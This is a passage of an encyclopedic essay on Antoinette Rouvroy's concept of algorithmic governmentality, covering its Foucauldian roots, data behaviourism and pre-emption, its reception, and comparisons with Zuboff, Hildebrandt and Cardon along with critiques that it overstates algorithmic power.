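# Reception and criticism of Antoinette Rouvroy's concept of algorithmic governmentality

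## What Rouvroy's concept claims and how it spread

Algorithmic governmentality is a concept in legal and political philosophy. It describes a way of governing people by automatically collecting data on their behaviour, searching the data for correlations and acting on the resulting predictions, without addressing anyone as a person who can reflect, give reasons or refuse. Antoinette Rouvroy, a legal philosopher at the University of Namur in Belgium, developed it with the philosopher Thomas Berns from around 2010. Lawyers, media theorists, scholars of borders and political theorists in Latin America have since taken it up. Critics mainly argue that it exaggerates the reach and novelty of algorithmic power and that it rests on too little evidence.

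The word "governmentality" comes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who introduced it in his 1978 lectures. He used it narrowly for the form of power over whole populations that developed with the modern state, and more broadly for any way of thinking or technique that guides people's conduct, whether in a ministry or a school. He also contrasted three ways of governing. Law forbids, discipline prescribes, and what he called security apparatuses let people and goods circulate while adjusting conditions so that an unwanted outcome cancels itself out or stays within bounds. One of his examples was the response to food shortages by eighteenth-century reformers, who preferred a free grain trade to bans on hoarding because they expected high prices to draw in supplies.

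It was unclear from the start how far algorithmic governmentality departs from Foucault's account of governing. In *Le nouveau pouvoir statistique*, an early sketch of the idea, Rouvroy and Berns (2010) called it incommensurable with the arts of governing that Foucault had described. Three years later they wrote that it corresponds fairly well to his security apparatuses, though it introduces new breaks within that model.

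### The argument of 2013

In *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation*, published in the French journal *Réseaux*, Rouvroy and Berns (2013) define algorithmic governmentality as a rationality that rests on the automated collection, aggregation and analysis of massive amounts of data to model, anticipate and affect possible behaviour in advance. They divide the process into three stages, but add that in practice the stages merge and work better as a result.

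The process begins with data collection. Governments gather data for security and for managing resources, companies for marketing, and scientists for research, while individuals post much of it themselves. Data are stored by default, mostly before anyone knows what they will be used for. Rouvroy and Berns emphasize how little this feels like an intrusion. A single purchase or journey is trivial, and people leave such traces behind more than they hand them over. Since nobody seems to have stolen anything, people have no occasion to object. Each trace also loses its context and becomes a bare signal, which seems objective because it is so trivial and unintended.

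The next step is data mining, the automated search for correlations. Rouvroy and Berns describe it as drawing hypotheses from the data, with little human intervention and no prior sorting of what matters from noise, whereas traditional statisticians start with a hypothesis and test it against figures. They worry that people will forget what correlations are, though they don't object to correlations themselves. They argue that scientists should keep doubting whether a correlation reflects a cause, and that it is the role of politics to refuse to act on correlations alone.

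In the last stage, an organisation applies a profile, meaning a pattern of correlated data drawn from many people, to one person to predict that person's credit, insurance risk or next purchase. People can usually see the individual facts about themselves but not the profile. The organisation also tends to act on their surroundings, and less and less on them directly. Rouvroy and Berns imagine a traveller who looks up a flight from Brussels to Pisa leaving in three days and finds a price of 180 euros. The traveller shops around and returns half an hour later, when the price has risen by 50 euros. The site has classed the traveller as a captive customer and raised the price to prompt an immediate purchase. On another computer, the ticket still costs 180 euros. Rouvroy and Berns introduce the price with the equivalent of "let's say" and don't name the airline, so the example illustrates the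 mechanism rather than documenting a test of it.

States governed with statistics long before algorithmic profiling, so Rouvroy and Berns have to explain what changed. Adolphe Quetelet, the nineteenth-century Belgian statistician, built his science around the "average man", who was both a description of a population and an ideal. Alain Desrosières, the historian of statistics to whose memory they dedicate the article, showed that statistics depend on agreed categories. An unemployment rate, for example, depends on a decision about who counts as unemployed, and people who dislike the rate can challenge that decision. Rouvroy and Berns argue that profiling does without both the average and agreed categories. It relates measurements to one another in constantly changing ways, and it includes the outliers that older statistics discarded. Supporters of algorithmic airport screening see this as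 an advantage, since a system blind to class and ethnicity seems to treat the businessman and the cleaner alike. Rouvroy and Berns object that it leaves people no category to dispute.

This is what they mean when they call the new rationality "a-normative". They write that the systems still arise from designers' intentions and customers' demands, but that the profile is not based on any general norm.

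Rouvroy and Berns's central claim is that every stage of algorithmic governmentality bypasses the subject, meaning a person who can reflect, give reasons, answer for acts and disobey. People are hardly asked for consent when their data is collected, data mining does not need anyone to form a hypothesis, and profiling changes what people can do without issuing a command they could defy. Older forms of power had to make people into subjects to work. Confession required a sinner who examined his own soul, and law required citizens who cared about equal treatment. Even the statistical concept of the average man gave individuals something to set themselves against, which a profile does not. The profile belongs to what Rouvroy and Berns call a "statistical double", and they object more to people having no relation with this double than to its exposing their private lives.

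Rouvroy and Berns hold that people keep their understanding and their will, but that power no longer addresses them chiefly through those capacities. Nor do they think that individuals are dissolving into data, since they observe that social networks produce "hyper-subjects" who are busy producing themselves. In their account, people have fewer occasions to become subjects, and fewer moments of recalcitrance, Rouvroy's word for the resistance that people and events offer to calculation. Part of the reason is that the systems never fail in a way that forces a crisis. When somebody departs from a profile, the departure becomes new data that improves the profile. A false alarm in the search for terrorists does not count as a failure either, because the purpose is to miss no real terrorist.

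In the rest of the article, Rouvroy and Berns ask whether any of this could be liberating. Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari had celebrated networks without centre or hierarchy, and Gilbert Simondon had argued that relations come before the individuals they connect. Rouvroy and Berns think data mining only appears to realise these ideas when it works on relations between data and ignores the people behind them. For Simondon, individuals take shape through tensions between things that do not fit together, and a system that absorbs every misfit removes those tensions. Rouvroy and Berns also ask what becomes of relations in which no other person is physically present, a concern later readers have taken up.

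### Data behaviourism and pre-emption

In *The end(s) of critique*, Rouvroy (2013) calls the theory of knowledge behind her argument "data behaviourism". The term refers to producing knowledge about future preferences, behaviour or events "without considering the subject's psychological motivations, speeches or narratives". It recalls behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied observable behaviour and left out the mind. A lender who works this way relies on the fact that people with similar data tend to miss more payments, without asking why the applicant missed one. Rouvroy deliberately sets aside whether such predictions are accurate and asks what people stop doing once they rely on them, such as interpreting an event or hearing someone out, and what is lost as a result.

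Rouvroy compares algorithmic government with law. A statute threatens a penalty but leaves people able to break it, even if they never do. That ability belongs to what she calls virtuality, meaning what a person could do or become but has not. She holds that virtuality is, paradoxically, part of what defines a subject. Algorithmic government, she argues, acts on the ability itself. It rearranges a physical or digital setting so that certain acts become impossible or unthinkable, or it sends alerts that trigger a reflex before the person can start to reflect.

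Rouvroy calls this pre-emption, and it differs from prevention. Prevention works on causes, as when a city opens youth clubs to reduce vandalism. Pre-emption leaves the causes alone and treats the expected event as if it had already happened. In *Of Data and Men*, a report for the Council of Europe, Rouvroy (2016) gives the examples of refusing to insure a potential fraudster and steering children towards occupations based on early profiles. She points out that the practice is hard to check because, once somebody has acted on a prediction, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

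Rouvroy's commercial example, taken from a January 2014 *Wall Street Journal* story, is Amazon, which had patented software for shipping goods to customers before they ordered them. She sees in it a possible move from an economy of intentions to an economy of instincts, because the parcel is on its way before the customer has turned a passing impulse into a wish they could state and perhaps reconsider. The example illustrates pre-emption in retail, but it is weak evidence that retailers work this way, since a patent doesn't show that the company ever used the method.

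### How the concept travelled

The concept appeared early in legal philosophy. *The end(s) of critique* was published in a volume on privacy and due process that Ekaterina de Vries edited with Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal theorist with her own account of how data-driven systems affect law. It offered lawyers an unusual defence of their own procedures. Rouvroy argues that court delays, which people criticise as inefficient, are useful because they give people a time and place to explain themselves and contest the norm that someone wants to apply to them.

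In her 2016 report, Rouvroy turned this defence into proposals. She wrote it for the committee responsible for Convention 108, the Council of Europe's treaty on personal data, but the views are her own. She argues that existing law is badly matched to profiling. Data protection law covers identifiable people, but profiling can work on anonymous data. Anti-discrimination law protects recognised groups, which may not match the categories an algorithm finds. Rouvroy argues that auditing algorithms for bias would not be enough, because justice is more than objectivity. She says people need to be able to challenge the decision itself, and she suggests reversing the burden of proof where they suspect that automatic recommendations have caused indirect discrimination.

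Rouvroy's concept both drew on French philosophy of technology and was discussed within it. The 2013 article borrowed Bernard Stiegler's idea of "proletarianisation", the loss of knowledge to machines that have absorbed it, which Stiegler extended from factory workers to doctors and managers. Rouvroy then presented her argument at Stiegler's seminar, and *The digital regime of truth* (Rouvroy and Stiegler, 2016) records their exchange. Both asked what happens to truth once data seem to need no interpretation, though Stiegler also had objections. Lacanian psychoanalysts took an interest in the concept too, and Rouvroy's *Governing Without Norms* (2018) appeared in a special issue on democracy of their journal, *Psychoanalytical Notebooks*. The concept probably appealed to them because psychoanalysis depends on a patient who speaks, while data behaviourism disregards speech.

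Liz Carey-Libbrecht translated the *Réseaux* article into English as *Algorithmic Governmentality and Prospects of Emancipation*. A shorter definition has also circulated in critical data studies, the field that examines how data are produced and whom they serve. In 2020 Rouvroy defined algorithmic governmentality as government of the social world through the processing of big data sets instead of through politics, law and social norms. Researchers who study online platforms have used this definition to discuss how users lose autonomy to systems they cannot see into. This idea is simpler than the original and partly different from it, because Rouvroy and Berns saw the main problem as the detachment of the statistical double, not pressure on anyone's privacy or freedom.

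The concept had an awkward relationship from the beginning with science and technology studies (STS), which examines how science and technology are made and used in practice. STS scholars typically ask how devices and the people around them shape one another. Rouvroy and Berns wrote that they neither ignored nor rejected that approach, but asked to look at something else. Their theory of power therefore set aside the usual STS question, which later field studies have taken up again.

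By 2021, international law scholars were writing of "regimes of algorithmic governmentality" in which they traced hierarchies of sex, class and race. In *On phantom publics, clusters, and collectives*, Petersmann and Van Den Meerssche (2024) draw on Rouvroy's argument as well as her term. Starting from the observation that algorithmic governmentality is changing how people relate to one another and form collectives, they examine what kind of category algorithms produce in digital border controls. Their work gives an empirical setting to the claim that profiling replaces agreed categories with ones that emerge from data.

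Spanish-language readers had a translation by 2016. A second, by Marie Lourties, appeared in the Quito journal *Ecuador Debate* in August 2018 as *Gobernabilidad algorítmica y perspectivas de emancipación* (Rouvroy and Berns, 2018). Lourties used *gobernabilidad* ("governability") in the title where other writers prefer *gubernamentalidad*, and both words remain in use. The uptake was substantial enough for Gonzalo Manzullo, a political theorist in Buenos Aires, to draw on a regional literature as well as the French original in *Poder e institución de lo social* (2026), published in an Ibero-American STS journal. Manzullo cites Flavia Costa for the point that algorithmic governmentality acts on everyone and on each person at once. Pablo Rodríguez replies that people may be formed as subjects within the data that Rouvroy and Berns place below the level of the person. Manzullo also uses Fernanda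 Bruno's Brazilian work on distributed surveillance, which dates from 2013 and was not influenced by the translations.

Manzullo adds that a handful of private platforms hold the data and the means to process them, and that states are increasingly their customers, a point the 2013 article left in the background. Manzullo also disputes the labels "apolitical" and "a-normative", arguing that a power which bypasses people's own account of themselves still shapes them. The essay's picture of a world no longer defined by human action alone comes from a "technopolitical manifesto" that Costa published with Javier Blanco and Emanuel Biset in 2025. The manifesto is better described as related to Rouvroy's concept than as an application of it.

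*Self and others in algorithmic governmentality* (2026), an article in *AI and Society*, relies heavily on Rouvroy and Berns's argument. It takes up the worry about relations without other people, and argues that algorithms break others down and recombine them until nobody can recognise them, which leaves the self too little room to develop. One of its words for what happens to these others is "averaged", although Rouvroy and Berns had announced a break with the average. Berns is still working on the concept. In *Algorithmic governmentality*, Berns, Alves and Morato (2026) invited papers for an international dossier for the centenary of Foucault's birth, with a deadline in July.

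By contrast, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) list the 2013 article among their references in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* but base their argument on other ideas. They ask what gives a state the ability and the legitimacy to govern digital systems and to govern with them, and they derive ten principles from those two requirements. They do not use Rouvroy's ideas of the avoided subject or the break with agreed categories in that derivation, although a citation count would still record the paper as uptake of her concept.

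## How it compares with Zuboff, Hildebrandt and Cardon

Three other scholars have written well-known accounts of the practices that worry Rouvroy. Shoshana Zuboff, an emerita professor at Harvard Business School, explains them by how companies make money. Mireille Hildebrandt examines how they affect law. Dominique Cardon, a French sociologist, studies the calculations and the people who design, use and dispute them.

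An invented example helps show where they differ. A customer of an online bookshop has bought two novels set in Naples. When she next opens the site, a third appears at the top of the page under the words "customers who bought these also bought". She ignores it, and that evening the shop emails her a discount.

Rouvroy emphasises how little the shop needed to know. The two novels may have been presents for the customer's father, but nobody asked, because the profile rests on what other buyers did. Gorriti (2021), in *Google y la gubernamentalidad algorítmica*, highlights a relevant sentence from the 2013 article, in which Rouvroy and Berns say that personalisation adapts people's desires to what is on sale more than it adapts the offer to their existing desires. The bookshop is a mild case, since the customer can delete the email. In a harsher example, from an interview with the Green European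 Journal, Rouvroy said an insurer might cancel someone's life insurance because of the company they keep, what they eat or how late they stay up watching films.

### Zuboff: a business model

In *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, Zuboff (2019) uses the history of Google to explain surveillance capitalism, her name for an economy that turns records of behaviour into predictions for sale. At first Google treated its search logs as waste. Then its engineers learned to use them to improve the search engine, so all the value users created went back into the service. After the dot-com crash, investors wanted revenue, and Google began using the logs to match advertisements to users. Its revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.

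Zuboff calls the data a company collects beyond what it needs to improve its products and services "behavioural surplus". Companies use this surplus to make "prediction products", which are calculations of what people will do now, soon or later, and sell them to businesses that profit from knowing. Zuboff says users are the source of the raw material for this trade, not its customers or its product.

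In Zuboff's account, competition drives the later steps. Larger and more varied datasets improve predictions, so companies extend their collection from the screen to cars, homes and bodies. Eventually they discover that the surest way to predict behaviour is to shape it. Zuboff calls the methods for doing this "economies of action". Her examples include a phrase inserted into a Facebook feed and a car engine that shuts down when the driver is late with an insurance payment. She also quotes the chief data scientist of a drugstore chain, who said that changing the actions of even five per cent of people means getting them to do something they otherwise would not have done. People who build such systems have reasons to exaggerate how powerful the systems are, so the quotation is better evidence of what companies want than of what they achieve.

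Zuboff insists that the cause is economic: "The economic orientation is the puppet master; technology is the puppet." When Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt explained that search engines retain information for some time, she replied that surveillance capitalism retains it, not search engines. She argues that the same machines could serve other ends. If a business model is to blame, a democracy can regulate or ban it.

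In the bookshop example, Zuboff would ask who pays for the prediction. A shop that uses purchase records only to help its customers find books puts the value back into its service. If it sells the top of the page to a publisher because this customer is likely to click, it is trading in behavioural surplus. If it also times the discount for the hour when she is most likely to give in, it is pursuing economies of action.

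Much of Zuboff's account is close to Rouvroy's. Zuboff describes a power that is "radically indifferent to our meanings and motives" and traces it to the behaviourism of the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Rouvroy similarly speaks of data behaviourism. Zuboff also says that this power does not try to make people conform to social norms, which recalls Rouvroy and Berns's label "a-normative".

Rouvroy and Zuboff differ over why everything has become calculable. When the *Green European Journal*'s interviewer brought up Zuboff's markets in future behaviour, Rouvroy answered with her own argument about risk and didn't discuss Zuboff. Asked later which political and economic interests had made everything calculable, she said that "big tech isn't the cause of this, there's an ideology". She meant the belief that everybody must constantly optimise themselves, which she connected with the wish, dating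 from the 1960s and 1970s, to be governed by nobody but oneself.

The disagreement between Rouvroy and Zuboff becomes clear when an organisation has nothing to sell. Suppose a welfare office scores claimants for their risk of fraud, using software its own staff wrote. This is plainly algorithmic governmentality, but it is hard to call it surveillance capitalism. A ban on selling predictions would end the problem Zuboff describes without affecting the welfare office's scoring.

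Neither writer keeps strictly to her side of this. Rouvroy told the same interviewer that industrial interests now determine what gets optimised. Rouvroy (2016), in *La gouvernementalité algorithmique*, had already asked what is new about this way of governing compared with capitalism and neoliberalism, a question her critics have pressed her on. Zuboff (2022), in *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?*, describes surveillance capitalism as the result of American democracy standing down, so she counts a political failure among its causes.

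Gorriti, a researcher in Córdoba, Argentina, has made the fullest comparison of Zuboff and Rouvroy in print, and uses Zuboff's history to add detail to Rouvroy and Berns's three stages. The example for data collection is Google's acquisition of the advertising company DoubleClick in 2008. Until then, Google's system for placing advertisements on other sites had recorded a visit only if the user clicked on one. DoubleClick's cookie, a small file that identifies a browser, let Google follow people across sites whether they clicked or not. For data mining, Gorriti borrows Zuboff's distinction between the public text that users read and write online and a "shadow text" that companies compile from their traces. Zuboff's "economies of action" correspond to the last stage. These details add a documented case to the 2013 argument, which had used an invented example about an airline ticket.

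Gorriti then argues that the two accounts rest on different ideas of the person. Zuboff's user is a sovereign individual whom companies rob of an inner life. Rouvroy and Berns think data mining never reaches an inner life, because it works on relations between fragments of many people's behaviour, so theft is the wrong word for the harm. If, as Zuboff argues, companies have taken over people's right to decide what to disclose, giving that right back would repair much of the harm. Rouvroy expects much less from this remedy. She told the *Green European Journal* that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, still focuses too much on the individual. She would prefer strong competition law and public rules on how organisations may use data, which she compares to toxic waste.

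Gorriti sides with Rouvroy and Berns, partly because Zuboff seems to describe a domination so complete that people can only disconnect. This reading is unfair to Zuboff's 2019 article, in which she calls surveillance capitalism "not inevitable" and asks what forms of collective action could tame or outlaw it. The sociologist Baptiste Kotras, by contrast, criticises Rouvroy and Zuboff together.

### Hildebrandt: law as text, code and prediction

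Of the three, Hildebrandt has worked most closely with Rouvroy. They edited *Law, Human Agency and Autonomic Computing* (2011), in which philosophers and lawyers asked what self-governing computer systems would mean for the idea of human agency. Coeckelbergh (2012) reviewed the book and described each editor's contribution. Rouvroy argued against the Cartesian subject, a mind conceived apart from its body, and raised the political side of the problem. Her chapter, *Technology, virtuality and utopia* (2011), argued that political vitality depends on the virtual quality of the self. Hildebrandt asked whether such systems undermine the conditions for holding someone criminally responsible, for instance because people do not know what is happening around them. Coeckelbergh welcomed the book but wondered why the subject was urgent, given that a picture of a fly on a urinal already steers behaviour.

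Hildebrandt's wider work on law and computation starts from the fact that modern law consists of written text, and that readers can disagree about what a text means. Suppose the bookshop's terms let customers return a "damaged" book, and a copy arrives with a creased cover. The customer and the shop can argue over the word, and a court can settle the argument with a decision that will guide the next reader. Hildebrandt regards this openness as a protection, because anyone bound by a rule can propose another reading of it, and whoever wants to enforce the rule has to answer them.

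If the shop turns the rule into software, a programmer must interpret it in advance, deciding what counts as damage before the book arrives and without hearing from the customer. The software then shows or hides the refund button accordingly. Hildebrandt calls this code-driven law and distinguishes it from data-driven law, which relies on prediction. A system trained on earlier disputes might estimate that customers with this sort of complaint usually lose, and the shop might refuse the refund on that basis. The shop would be extending past decisions to a new case without giving the customer a reason she could dispute.

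Hildebrandt argues for "legal protection by design" rather than for keeping computers away from anything that affects people's rights. This approach means building systems so that the people they affect can find out about a decision and contest it in court, and giving democratic institutions a say in what the design must include. It differs from programming a rule so that nobody can break it, which would remove the room for disobedience that Rouvroy also values.

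She thinks this is possible because designers always have a choice about what to measure. In *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architecture*, slides for a conference on AI in finance, Hildebrandt (2022) argued that what matters is incomputable, that it can nevertheless be made computable, and that this can happen in different ways, "and that difference matters". To compute justice, for example, a designer needs a measurable proxy, such as equal shares, and other people can then argue for a better one.

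In *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, Hildebrandt (2022) applies the idea to recommender systems. A bookshop cannot observe which novel a customer would love, so it has to use proxies such as her clicks and purchases. The people who pay for the system mainly want sales or advertising revenue. Hildebrandt therefore expects it to favour lucrative preferences, and so to help produce the preferences it supposedly discovers. Providers arrange what users can and cannot do, and a talk summary from VUB, her university in Brussels, describes EU law as using the same technique on providers.

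The article discusses the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, which limit how companies may target people, and the AI Act, which requires documented evidence that high-risk systems are reliable and responsibly designed. The EU has since postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, and a bookshop's recommendations are unlikely to count as high-risk anyway. The customer in the example would have to rely mainly on data protection law.

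Hildebrandt asks whether recommender systems do what their makers claim, whereas Rouvroy leaves aside whether predictions work. Lawyers can use Hildebrandt's question because a court or a regulator can test a claim about performance.

Rouvroy and Hildebrandt also favour different protections. Rouvroy defends the hearing, where a person can speak outside the calculation. *The end(s) of critique* contrasts profiling with benchmarking, which also reduces people's work to figures but uses measures that, ideally, those people have negotiated. Rouvroy considers benchmarking compatible with due process for that reason. Hildebrandt seems to want a similar negotiation over the proxies a system uses. Rouvroy might reply that such negotiation is still about measurement, and that justice requires more.

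The gap is smaller on policy. In an interview with the French statistical journal Statistique & Société, Rouvroy said public control of decision systems, through law or professional codes, would be better than giving individuals more power over their data. Coeckelbergh describes the editors' chapters but doesn't compare their positions, leaving the comparison to the reader.

### Cardon: four kinds of calculation

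Rouvroy and Berns published their 2013 article in number 177 of the journal *Réseaux*. Cardon's study of PageRank, Google's method of ranking pages, appeared in the same issue, according to a citation in Cavallari's (2015) review of Cardon's book *À quoi rêvent les algorithmes ?*. This does not show that Cardon edited the issue or agreed with them.

The book, whose title means "What do algorithms dream of?", distinguishes four kinds of calculation by what they measure and by where they stand in relation to the web. A large bookshop's site could use all of them:

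| Kind | Position | What it measures | In the bookshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Beside the web | Views and clicks, like television ratings | A list of the most viewed books |
| Authority | Above the web | Links from sites that themselves receive many links, as in PageRank | Books that respected reviewers' sites link to |
| Reputation | Within the web | Likes, shares and ratings that users give one another | Star ratings |
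| Prediction | Below the web | Traces of behaviour, compared with those of similar people | "Customers also bought" |

In another review, *Dominique Cardon, À quoi rêvent les algorithmes*, Cousin (2016) explains that each kind grew partly out of the weaknesses of the others. According to Cavallari, counting clicks favoured the safe and the middling. Ranking by links was better, until website owners set up fake sites to link to their clients. Ratings and comments then multiplied until they were almost impossible to interpret, so designers turned from what people say, which Cardon calls "signals", to what they do, which he calls "traces". A review that the bookshop's customer writes is a signal, while the time she spends on a page is a trace. Cardon finds that algorithms work best when they use traces to connect signals.

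Cardon's description of prediction is very close to Rouvroy's. He calls it "radical behaviourism" and stresses that it looks for correlations without a prior theory. In one of his examples, insurers noticed that people who buy felt pads for their table legs tend to be careful, and could therefore offer them a discount. He also thinks that personalisation appeals to people because they distrust institutions that sort them into groups. Rouvroy said much the same to the *Green European Journal*, speaking of "a kind of hate of the average".

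Cardon and Rouvroy disagree about why prediction succeeds. Cardon asks whether algorithms work because people's behaviour is regular, or whether following algorithms makes it regular. He cites a study of 10 million American accounts by Facebook's researchers, which found that users narrowed what they saw more than the company's ranking did. The researchers were assessing their employer's product, but the result did not surprise Cardon, since people mostly make friends with those who share their opinions. In a third review, *À quoi rêvent les algorithmes ?*, Hallé (2016) adds that most algorithms that work confirm patterns of taste that sociologists already knew. On this view, an algorithm offers a customer another Neapolitan novel because her habits are as predictable as a sociologist would expect. The results of profiling therefore reflect the social world that Rouvroy and Berns say it does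 without. Cardon worries that a loop between the traces people leave and the options they are offered will lock them into conformity.

Cardon also resists treating algorithmic power as one thing. *Le pouvoir des algorithmes* (2018) sets out the different meanings that people give to the phrase. These differences matter in the bookshop, where a customer who suspects that the star ratings are fake has a different complaint from one who finds the recommendations narrow, and each needs a different remedy. Rouvroy and Berns's single rationality describes the recommendations well but the ratings rather poorly, since ratings depend on people expressing a judgement.

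Cardon gives users a larger role. They can learn how the calculations work and remain able to return to what he calls "manual mode", which in a bookshop would mean browsing the shelves unaided. The reason, according to Hallé, is that predictions are often wrong and databases are full of noise. Cardon also proposes auditing how companies have used people's data. Cousin reports that internet users, hackers and feminists already monitor the associations that platforms suggest, and have made the largest companies explain their methods.

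In *Algorithmes et régulation des territoires*, Cardon and Crépel examined how such disputes arise. They gathered 41 cases from the press between September 2017 and April 2018 and focused on 19 that involved platforms such as Uber, Airbnb and the navigation app Waze. In each case they looked for the accuser, the algorithm, the supposed cause and the victim. Victims seldom made the accusation themselves, and researchers, associations and regulators usually spoke for them. The exceptions were cases where people were losing money. Restaurant owners, for example, complained to the newspaper *Libération* about their ranking on delivery apps.

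This partly supports Rouvroy's claim that people have little occasion to object to profiling, but it also shows that others can create the occasion for them. Because the cases come from newspapers, they can't be used to estimate how many grievances had no spokesperson. A related paper, *Les glitchs, ces moments où les algorithmes tremblent*, by Meunier, Ricci, Cardon, Crépel and colleagues, studies the moments when algorithms falter. Rouvroy and Berns had argued that these systems absorb their failures before those failures can provoke a crisis.

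Cardon and Crépel also found that people disagreed about what had caused the trouble. They attribute this disagreement to the way algorithms work. A program does not understand principles, so its designers need a procedure that approximates them. This is close to Hildebrandt's point about proxies. For example, during the 2017 California fires, Waze sent drivers towards the flames because it was minimising travel time and the closed roads were empty.

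In Jerusalem, the mayor accused Waze of making a political choice by routing drivers around the city's eastern neighbourhoods. The company answered that users had reported those areas as dangerous and that it worked with the Israeli police. Palestinians then objected that the app did not mark settlements that could be dangerous for them. All sides were disputing the category "dangerous", though Rouvroy and Berns say profiling prevents such disputes. However, users and police had supplied that label, and people may find it much harder to dispute an unnamed pattern that software has found in their data.

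## Whether it overstates the reach and novelty of algorithmic power

Some of Rouvroy's statements leave her open to the charge of exaggeration. In the transcript that she and Stiegler published of her October 2014 talk at his Paris seminar, she says that "the very notion of subject is itself being completely eliminated". She argued that software collects fragments smaller than a person and recombines them into profiles that cover many people, so the person never appears. She also said that pre-emption is an "absolutely new" way of acting on the future, under which the possibility of disobeying "disappears entirely". *La vie n'est pas donnée* (Rouvroy 2017) concludes that algorithmic governmentality has no world, no life and no subjects.

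Critics accuse Rouvroy of totalisation, meaning that she describes a form of power as if nothing lay outside it. In a 2017 footnote, she stretches the concept of algorithmic governmentality far enough to call Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign exemplary of government by data. Her reason is that the campaign used software to derive a programme from 25,000 answers to a door-to-door questionnaire, and she objects that nobody had debated the answers. But the campaign had asked people what they thought and they had replied in words, so it hardly ignored what they said.

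The strong statements are also hard to reconcile with the 2013 article, in which Rouvroy and Berns held that people keep their understanding and their will. When an interviewer asked what she meant by the disappearance of the subject, Rouvroy (2016), in *Le gouvernement algorithmique ou l’art de ne pas changer le monde*, answered that nobody simply is a subject and that people keep becoming subjects. They do so partly by stating their motives and intentions to themselves and others, including intentions they never act on. A personalised service responds before people have put a wish into words, so they have less need to state their motives and intentions. On this reading, people lose occasions to become subjects, and the 2014 sentence overstates the 2013 argument. Rouvroy also said that algorithmic governmentality does not completely replace the older forms of power Foucault described, and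 that neutralising uncertainty is different from eradicating it, which she thinks is probably impossible.

Rouvroy also does not think that profiling has robbed people of an independence they once had. "We have never been autonomous," she told the seminar, where she described the self-governing rational subject as a useful fiction, especially for law. Her idea of virtuality is meant to leave room for freedom even if everything people do has a cause. She borrows the novelist Robert Musil's definition of freedom as the power to do voluntarily what one wants involuntarily. By 2017 she conceded that most behaviour is roughly predictable, because so much of it is habit. She thinks nobody can calculate how people will account for their behaviour afterwards. A profile might predict, for example, that a man will stay in the same job for thirty years, but not whether he will come to see those years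 as loyalty or as timidity.

This concession answers one easy objection, that people were predictable long before anyone profiled them. It also narrows her claim to the harm done when institutions stop asking people for their own account, which they can do whether or not their predictions control anyone.

### What the data leave out

At the seminar, Rouvroy said the claim to cover everything belongs to Big Data ideology, the belief that data are complete and need no interpretation. She then named three remainders that escape the data and can feed recalcitrance. The first is the unrealised past, meaning the abandoned projects and unbuilt utopias that people draw on when they imagine something different. Records leave these out because they contain only what happened. The second is the open future, for which she cited Spinoza's remark that nobody knows what a body can do. The third is whatever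 cannot be digitised, such as misery and pity.

She illustrated the last of these with a judge deciding whether to release a prisoner. Software built on the profiles of typical reoffenders gives the prisoner a risk score. The judge may ignore it, but following the recommendation is much safer, because a judge who releases a high-risk prisoner takes personal responsibility for any new offence. The judge can still feel pity, but acting on it has become risky. In the 2016 interview, Rouvroy argued that a decision is just because the person who makes it can give reasons that fit the particular case and stand by them, and that agreement with a calculation is no substitute.

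The example is a good one, but it supports a weaker claim than the one she made in the same talk. The score puts pressure on the judge's sense of responsibility rather than bypassing the judge. It can do this because judges think ahead and fear blame, and governments have long relied on that fear to manage their officials. The score may well bypass the prisoner, if nobody asks what the prisoner has to say.

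Stiegler objected to Rouvroy's distinction between what can and cannot be digitised. He said that everything can be digitised, and that what matters is whether it can be reduced to calculation. He had used digital tools for his dissertation and later worked with the French National Library on machines that supported interpretation as well as computing. He explained the distinction in Kant's terms: the understanding analyses what experience supplies, and a machine can take over much of that work, but reason has the different task of deciding what to aim at.

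The judge's case shows why his distinction is better. A prisoner's letter asking for mercy can be scanned, stored and searched, but that doesn't settle whether to grant the request. The unrealised past can also be in the data, as when an archive digitises the plans of a city that nobody built, but people still have to decide what to do about it.

Rouvroy accepted the distinction between reason and understanding, but she again appealed to the body. She said that birth, illness, pain and death affect people in ways that are "for the moment not digitizable", and that this produces the empathy without which a common life might be unbearable. The words "for the moment" weaken her defence because they make it depend on what sensors cannot yet record. She also defended failure as a source of resistance. A designer friend had told her that his mistakes used to stay visible on paper and sometimes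 led to something interesting, whereas on a tablet he deleted them. She concluded that people need techniques for keeping their failures.

The remainders only partly answer the charge of totalisation. They show that Rouvroy thinks power has an outside, but not how much people can do from there. The clearest case is the open, unrealised future. Rouvroy recalled that she had earlier called it the target of algorithmic governmentality, and she now called it a source of recalcitrance as well. Both may be true, but the remainders give no way of telling how often pre-emption succeeds.

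### Whether such systems can last or change

Stiegler also thought Rouvroy had made algorithmic governmentality sound too stable. He called the systems entropic, meaning that they destroy the variety they depend on. He cited Frédéric Kaplan's argument that Google profits from language and will eventually have nothing left to exploit if its methods wear down the differences within and between languages. He also cited the financial crisis, during which Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, admitted to Congress in 2008 that the models he had trusted were built on only twenty years of data. Stiegler expected automation to undermine itself similarly, by eliminating the jobs whose wages pay for the goods.

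Stiegler gave no date for the collapse, and profiling is more widespread now than it was in 2014. His practical proposal does not depend on the prediction, however. He rejected a ban on big data and wanted people to be able to "de-automatise", or interrupt an automatic process where somebody needs to interpret and decide. His institute was developing tools for this. He also hoped that automation could free time for study and reflection, which in the ancient world had been a privilege of the nobility.

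In reply, Rouvroy agreed that the systems were irrational. She also agreed with Stiegler that law cannot be reduced to fact, and gave the example of a confession, which a court treats as true because the law gives it that value, whatever happened. She worried that lawyers were giving up the law's independence from fact by relying on facts supplied by economists. But she said big data and profiling are symptoms of a kind of laziness that makes people let algorithms decide for them.

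This reply makes her position more plausible but her strongest claims less plausible. If people have grown reluctant to interpret and decide, they might become less reluctant, and better software might help them. Rouvroy said as much in 2017, when she wrote that big data and algorithms mostly served predatory interests but could equally make people more sensitive to individual cases and to the chance that things will turn out differently. She wrote that the outcome depends on how the parameters are set, which she called a political matter. This view is close to Stiegler's, and it appears two pages after her statement that algorithmic governmentality has no subjects.

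### Machines that do not simply follow a programme

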